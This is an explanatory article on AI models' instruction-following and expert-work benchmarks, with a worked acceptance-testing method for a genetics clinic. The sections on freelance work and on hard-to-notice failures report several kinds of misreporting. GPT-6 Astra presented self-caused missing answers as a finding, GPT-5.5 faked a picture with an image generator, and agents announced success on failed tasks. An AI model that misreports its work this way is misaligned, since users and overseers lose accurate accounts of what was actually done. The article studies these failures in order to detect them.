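Most studies so far have tested small open models from 2023 to 2025, because researchers can download the base and tuned versions and compare them. A hospital or law firm choosing a model at the end of 2026 is more likely to consider Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or one of the Gemini 4 models. The developers of these models don't release the base versions, so outsiders can't measure the effect of tuning, but they can test how well the models do expert work and how often they ignore an instruction.

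### Freelance projects and office work

Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, completed 41.3 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. The page lists 21.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5 per cent.

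The index consists of real freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that people compare the model's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same job, and the model succeeds if its work is at least as good. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/240, which implies 240 projects and a margin of error of about ±6 points on Fable 5.2's score, much smaller than its lead.

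But each project gets a single verdict, so the score can't show how often a model ignored the client's instructions. In one project, the client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5, an earlier version, made the ring, but its rounded prongs looked amateurish. In another, the client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude model and then faked the picture with an image generator. The index would record both as failures, even though only GPT-5.5 replaced part of the task with an easier one.

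*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks that people at Epoch AI, a research group, do in their jobs. None of the six met Epoch's standard for its employees, although Fable 5.2 and Astra have the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability.

An October version of the test shows how strict that standard is. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks in five areas, such as designing graphics and planning research. Each model got its own workspace, roughly the background a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the graders' requirements. A task counts as ready for automation only at 100 per cent. The team had also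 removed one chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, so the remaining tasks are those that are still hard for models.

One of the failures resembles a problem with the gene syllogisms. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. A check on whether Astra followed its instructions might have found nothing wrong, because it had run the experiment and written it up.

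Epoch's percentage is also an average over many requirements, some about the brief and others about quality. Neither test includes base models or matched tasks on everyday subjects. The tests show that the best tuned models can now do a good deal of professional work but still fall short on much of it. We can't tell from these results how many of the failures were ignored instructions, or whether an unfamiliar field caused any of them.

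### Law, medicine, finance and science

In law, a model can meet most of the requirements of its tasks but fully complete few of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers a test of legal work by AI agents. According to results a reader listed in a Hacker News discussion of the *System Card*, Mythos 5 met an average of 92.0 per cent of the criteria for a task, but it met all of them in only 16.91 per cent of tasks.

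These figures are compatible. If a model meets each criterion independently with a probability of 0.92, it will meet all 21 criteria on a list about 17 per cent of the time:

$$0.92^{21} \approx 0.17$$

A lawyer checking such work would typically have to find one or two faults in an otherwise fine document. The real lists may be longer than 21 items, because faults tend to occur together. The figures don't show whether the missed criteria concerned instructions or the law.

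In the same list, Mythos 5 scored 66.0 per cent on HealthBench Professional, a medical test. On a test of biology problems, the scores were 83.9 per cent for problems that people could solve and 46.1 per cent for those they found difficult. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 52.6 per cent in agentic scientific research, where the model uses software tools for a longer piece of work.

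Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) also cover finance in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They tested new models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including biology, law and quantitative trading. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did poorly at software engineering, so a high overall rank does not guarantee good work in a particular field. The test also averages only 19 tasks per field, too few to reliably find an occasional lapse. A model that ignored an instruction in one task out of 20 would have a 38 per cent chance of completing 19 tasks without a lapse.

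AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, comes closer to separating compliance from overall quality. It reports the share of written requirements that a model met, and also an Elo rating, which is a score based on head-to-head comparisons of the models' work:

| Model | Requirements met (per cent) | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 66.1 | 1785 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.8 | 1611 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 61.5 | 1669 |
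| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.2 | 1800 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.0 | 1569 |

Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, points out that Fable 5.2 met more of the requirements but Opus 5.5 did slightly better head to head. The contrast between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon is sharper. They met almost the same share of the requirements, yet Opus 5.5 is 189 points ahead in the ratings. On the usual Elo scale, a judge would prefer Opus 5.5's work with probability

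$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-189/400}} \approx 0.75$$

The two models are similar at meeting the stated requirements, which the ratings alone don't show. The requirements probably include getting facts right as well as following the brief, so the first column doesn't measure only compliance.

### How older models did in medicine

Much of the worry about instruction following in medicine comes from a 2024 study in *Nature Medicine* by Hager and colleagues. They tested models built on Meta's Llama 2 on 2,400 real patient cases involving four common abdominal conditions. The models diagnosed patients significantly less accurately than doctors did, didn't follow diagnostic or treatment guidelines, and often failed to follow the researchers' instructions. The models' answers also depended on the amount and order of information in the prompt.

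Failing to follow a guideline is different from failing to follow an instruction. If a guideline calls for a physical examination before a scan, a model that skips the examination has made a medical mistake, even if it followed every instruction in the prompt. The study compared the models with doctors rather than base models, so it can't show whether tuning caused either problem.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations*, tested models of about the same age and counted several kinds of faulty output separately from accuracy. They called output "missing" if the model didn't provide what the prompt requested, "inconsistent" if similar inputs led to different outputs, and "hallucinated" if it didn't address the input. This use of "hallucinated" is much closer to ignoring the task than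 to the usual meaning of inventing facts.

Llama 2 was asked to assign categories to biomedical papers in one dataset, with no worked examples in the prompts. It produced 102 hallucinated outputs (32 per cent) and 69 inconsistent ones (22 per cent). All three models took the same 12 tests, and without worked examples GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did much better on average than Llama 2. The size of the problem therefore varied greatly between models, even in 2024.

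The newer medical scores come from different tests, so they can't show how much remains of the weakness that Hager and colleagues found. Running a current model on the same cases, with the information given in several orders, would measure that more directly than another set of exam questions. Models are generally getting much better at professional work, and results for Llama 2 are a poor guide to how Fable 5.2 would handle a patient's records.

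### Compliance in business use

*The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, January 2026) compares models, scoring compliance with instructions and accuracy separately. The researchers took 600 queries from an internal benchmark at their company, Yellow.ai, and gave each model relevant passages to answer from. The instructions covered five business roles, such as an IT support agent that has to answer in no more than four sentences, avoid jargon and finish with a follow-up question. Every model received the same prompts, which contained no worked examples.

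A language model then counted the rules that each reply broke. The table shows seven of the 13 results. The third column is the number of violations divided by 600, assuming that each model answered each query once:

| Model | Violations | Violations per reply | Share of replies rated correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium) | 660 | 1.10 | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 731 | 1.22 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4.1 | 782 | 1.30 | 0.87 |
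| o4-mini | 812 | 1.35 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,061 | 1.77 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1,077 | 1.80 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,330 | 2.22 | 0.76 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini were equally accurate, but GPT-4.1 mini broke 47 per cent more rules. An accuracy score alone would not have shown this difference. Even GPT-5, the best of the 13 models, broke more than one rule per reply on average, on subjects that any support desk handles. A tester who saw the same results on genomics questions might have wrongly blamed the specialised subject.

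The totals don't give a compliance rate, because one reply can contain several violations. If GPT-5's 660 violations were scattered at random, about a third of its replies would have broken no rule. That share could be much higher if the violations clustered in the harder queries.

The exact numbers are also open to doubt. Claude Sonnet 4 counted the violations, but it was also one of the models being compared, and came third. Tripathi and colleagues say its verdicts agreed well with people's on a sample, but they don't give a figure. They told it to find implicit rules as well as explicit ones, so the number of rules a reply could break wasn't fixed.

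Some of the instructions contradicted each other. The IT support agent had to answer off-topic requests with "Sorry, I can't help you with that," but the general prompt added to each role required "I am sorry I cannot answer your query with my current capability," so a reply with only one of these sentences would break an instruction.

The definition of accuracy is unclear too. The text defines a correct reply as one that is accurate *and* follows all the instructions, but the prompt for the accuracy grader mentions only the question, the search results and the answer. If the definition in the text applied, all of GPT-5's 660 violations would fall in the 12 per cent of replies that weren't correct, an average of about nine per incorrect reply. It is more likely that the replies were graded as the prompt describes.

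Yellow.ai builds support agents for business clients, so it benefits if companies believe that ordinary chat models need expert help to follow their rules. But it didn't enter a model of its own and has no obvious reason to favour GPT-5 over Gemini. Its queries are closer to real use than those in most benchmarks, although outsiders can't inspect its internal dataset.

Tripathi and colleagues conclude that models which reason before answering follow instructions better. Gemini 2.5 Flash's violations did fall from 1,202 to 1,094 when it could reason first, but Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 broke far fewer rules without reasoning than DeepSeek-R1 did with it. The study is good evidence that accuracy and compliance need separate scores. It is weak evidence about how often a current model would ignore an expert, because all of these models are now old and the study included no specialised subjects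 or base models.

### Failures that are hard to notice

Developers who don't worry much about ignored instructions have a reasonable argument. A program can reject a reply in the wrong form, ask again, and pass repeated failures to a person. If 5 per cent of replies have the wrong form and a second attempt is independent of the first, only one case in 400 fails twice. Changing the wording for the second attempt helps, because an identical prompt may produce the same reply. Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with only 14 per cent of the simplest gene prompts, which any laboratory that tried it would have noticed within minutes.

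The argument is weaker for a reply that has the right form but doesn't do what was asked. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* reports that models often announce success when they have failed. The benchmark asks AI agents to complete tasks across several business applications, then checks whether they made the right changes. In one analysis, the agent reported that the task was done in 72 per cent of Opus's failures, 84 per cent of GPT-5.4's and 91 per cent of Gemini's. Zapier sells automation software and designed the test itself, but other developers can run the same kind of check.

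Better models may be harder to check. Ethan Mollick, a writer on AI who had early access to Fable 5.2, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. A doctor who has read 200 good summaries in a row may not look closely enough at the next one to notice that it summarises the wrong admission.

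For expert use, fluent answers to the wrong question seem a more serious problem than replies in the wrong form. Suppose that, of 10,000 replies, 200 have the wrong form and 20 are fluent answers to a different question. A program catches all 200. If the experts who read the rest notice 70 per cent of the off-task answers, they miss six, and those six do all the harm. The 70 per cent is made up, but a workplace can measure its own rate by planting known off-task replies among practice cases, with the staff's agreement, and counting how many the staff spot.

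### Cases and instructions for an acceptance test

An organisation can look for both kinds of failure with an acceptance test, a set of checks that a model must pass before anyone relies on it. For example, a genetics clinic might want a model to read laboratory reports about variants, which are differences in a patient's DNA. For each variant, the model should find the laboratory's classification, one of five standard labels from benign to pathogenic.

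The clinic should begin by removing anything that identifies a patient from recent reports, then draw cases from them at random, because staff who pick cases by hand tend to choose tidy ones. Some reports should lack a classification, to test whether the model invents one. Short cases aren't necessarily easier for models. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates were no lower on projects that took people longer. Using private records also helps because models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Zapier keeps its leaderboard tasks private too.

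Next, the clinic writes instructions that it can check. "Be helpful and precise" is no use for this purpose. The following three are better:

1. Copy the name of the variant from the request.
2. Give one of the five labels, or write "not stated".
3. Quote the sentence in the report that supports the label, or write "none".

A program can check that the name matches, that the label is on the list and that the quoted sentence appears in the report. A general essay about the gene would fail all three checks. A fluent answer about another variant in the same report would usually fail the name check, so the program can catch an error that people might overlook. A colleague should also look for contradictions between the instructions, such as the two different apologies in Yellow.ai's prompts.

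These checks don't catch every error. A model might name the right variant but quote a real sentence that has nothing to do with it, so someone with relevant training still has to read a sample of the replies.

### Scoring the replies

A geneticist now marks each label as right or wrong, ideally without knowing which model produced it, and the program records whether the reply followed the instructions. The results for 300 cases might look like this:

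| | Right label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Followed every instruction | 273 | 12 |
| Broke an instruction | 9 | 6 |

The compliance rate is 285 out of 300, or 95 per cent. The conditional accuracy is 273 out of 285, or about 96 per cent. A single score requiring both would be 91 per cent and would not separate broken instructions from wrong labels. A clearer prompt could fix the nine replies that had the right label but broke an instruction. It probably won't help with the 12 that followed every instruction but had the wrong label, which no format check can find.

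Grading with another model saves time but can badly distort the results. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to grade models' work on freelance projects and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on four earlier models. It then gave two newer models success rates of 17.9 and 18.8 per cent, whereas human judges gave them 6.3 and 8.3. It still ranked the models mostly correctly. A clinic could therefore use an automated grader to compare prompts, but it needs human verdicts to decide whether a model is good enough.

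The clinic then needs a control on a familiar subject. Inspection reports on household boilers would do if they have a similar layout and give each boiler a name and a grade from one to five. If the model follows the instructions in 297 of 300 boiler reports and 285 of 300 genetic ones, the difference is 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points. That would be fair evidence of a problem with the specialised reports, and examples from the field might help. If the two rates are about equal, the clinic should look at its prompt instead.

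If the base version is available, testing it on the same two sets of reports would also give the gap difference. A clinic that only wants to know whether a model is safe to use can skip this step.

### What 300 clean replies prove

Now suppose that the model follows every instruction in all 300 cases. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this probability drops to 5 per cent:

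$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

If a model answers 300 test cases without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 1 per cent. When there are no failures, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so it is about 3 per cent for 100 cases and 10 per cent for 30. A single failure in 300 cases raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

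Requiring a perfect result can also rule out a suitable model. A model that fails in one case in 500 would get through 300 cases without a failure only 55 per cent of the time, so a clinic that can tolerate this failure rate would reject it nearly half the time. The clinic should decide in advance how many failures to allow, and test more cases if it allows any.

The calculation applies only to cases like those in the test. A test on 300 reports from one laboratory is weak evidence of how the model will handle another laboratory's layout. The calculation also applies only to the type of failure the testers counted. A model could follow its instructions in all 300 replies and still give any number of wrong labels.

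Longer jobs need a much lower failure rate. If an agent complies with 99 per cent of its instructions and works through 50 independent steps, the probability that it follows all of them is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

About four jobs in ten would contain at least one lapse. To complete 50 steps without a lapse 95 per cent of the time, the agent would have to comply at about 99.9 per cent of steps, and demonstrating that rate would take about 2,900 clean steps. In practice, lapses often cluster. An agent that misunderstands a job at the start may go wrong at every step of that job but at no step of the others, in which case far more than 61 per cent of jobs would be clean. It is therefore better to test whole jobs than to estimate the share of clean jobs from single steps.

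### Rewording, refusals and updates

The clinic should then test reworded prompts, since users won't all write the same way. It can also change the order of the information, which affected the answers of the models that Hager and colleagues tested. It should score each version separately, because an average would hide a bad one. If compliance falls from 99 to 90 per cent with one version, the clinic can either fix the wording that staff use or choose a more consistent model.

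Reworded prompts don't count as extra independent cases. If the clinic takes 30 reports and presents each in ten ways, it has 300 replies, but the replies about one report will tend to succeed or fail together. With $m$ versions of each report and a correlation of $\rho$ between the results for the same report, the replies are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{300}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 55, and the upper limit after a clean result rises from 1 per cent to over 5.

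Refusals and changes of model need their own column in the log. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found that Claude Fable 5 was replaced by the older Opus 4.8 on roughly 8 per cent of the tasks in the company's main index, mostly science questions. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers in Fable's score, while another company, Vals AI, published one set of scores that counted such answers and one that did not.

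Both scores are useful to a clinic, since the combined score describes the replies staff would actually receive and the other describes only the contracted model. If 24 of 300 replies came from a different model, only the other 276 are evidence about the model under test. Customers who use Fable 5.2 through the API have to set up the handover themselves, and until they do, refusals will appear as failures. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos instead.

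Finally, the clinic has to repeat the test after every update. Fable 5.1 scored 17.9 per cent on the Remote Labor Index and its successor scored 41.3 per cent, so an evaluation can go out of date within months. A model that improves greatly on average can also start failing at a particular task. The safeguards can change while the model's name stays the same, as they did when Anthropic adjusted Fable 5's biology filter to reduce false positives. The clinic also has to retest after a change of settings. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 did worse on one coding test at its maximum effort than at the next level down.

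Running the old and new versions on the same cases makes small changes easier to detect. Only the cases where the two versions differ matter. If the versions are equally reliable, each such case is as likely to favour one as the other. Six cases that only the old version handled properly, and none that only the new one did, would be a surprising result. The probability of a split that lopsided in either direction is

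$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 \approx 0.03$$

The clinic should also set aside some cases that nobody uses to improve the prompt. After several rounds of adjustment, a prompt may work much better on the original 300 reports than on next month's.
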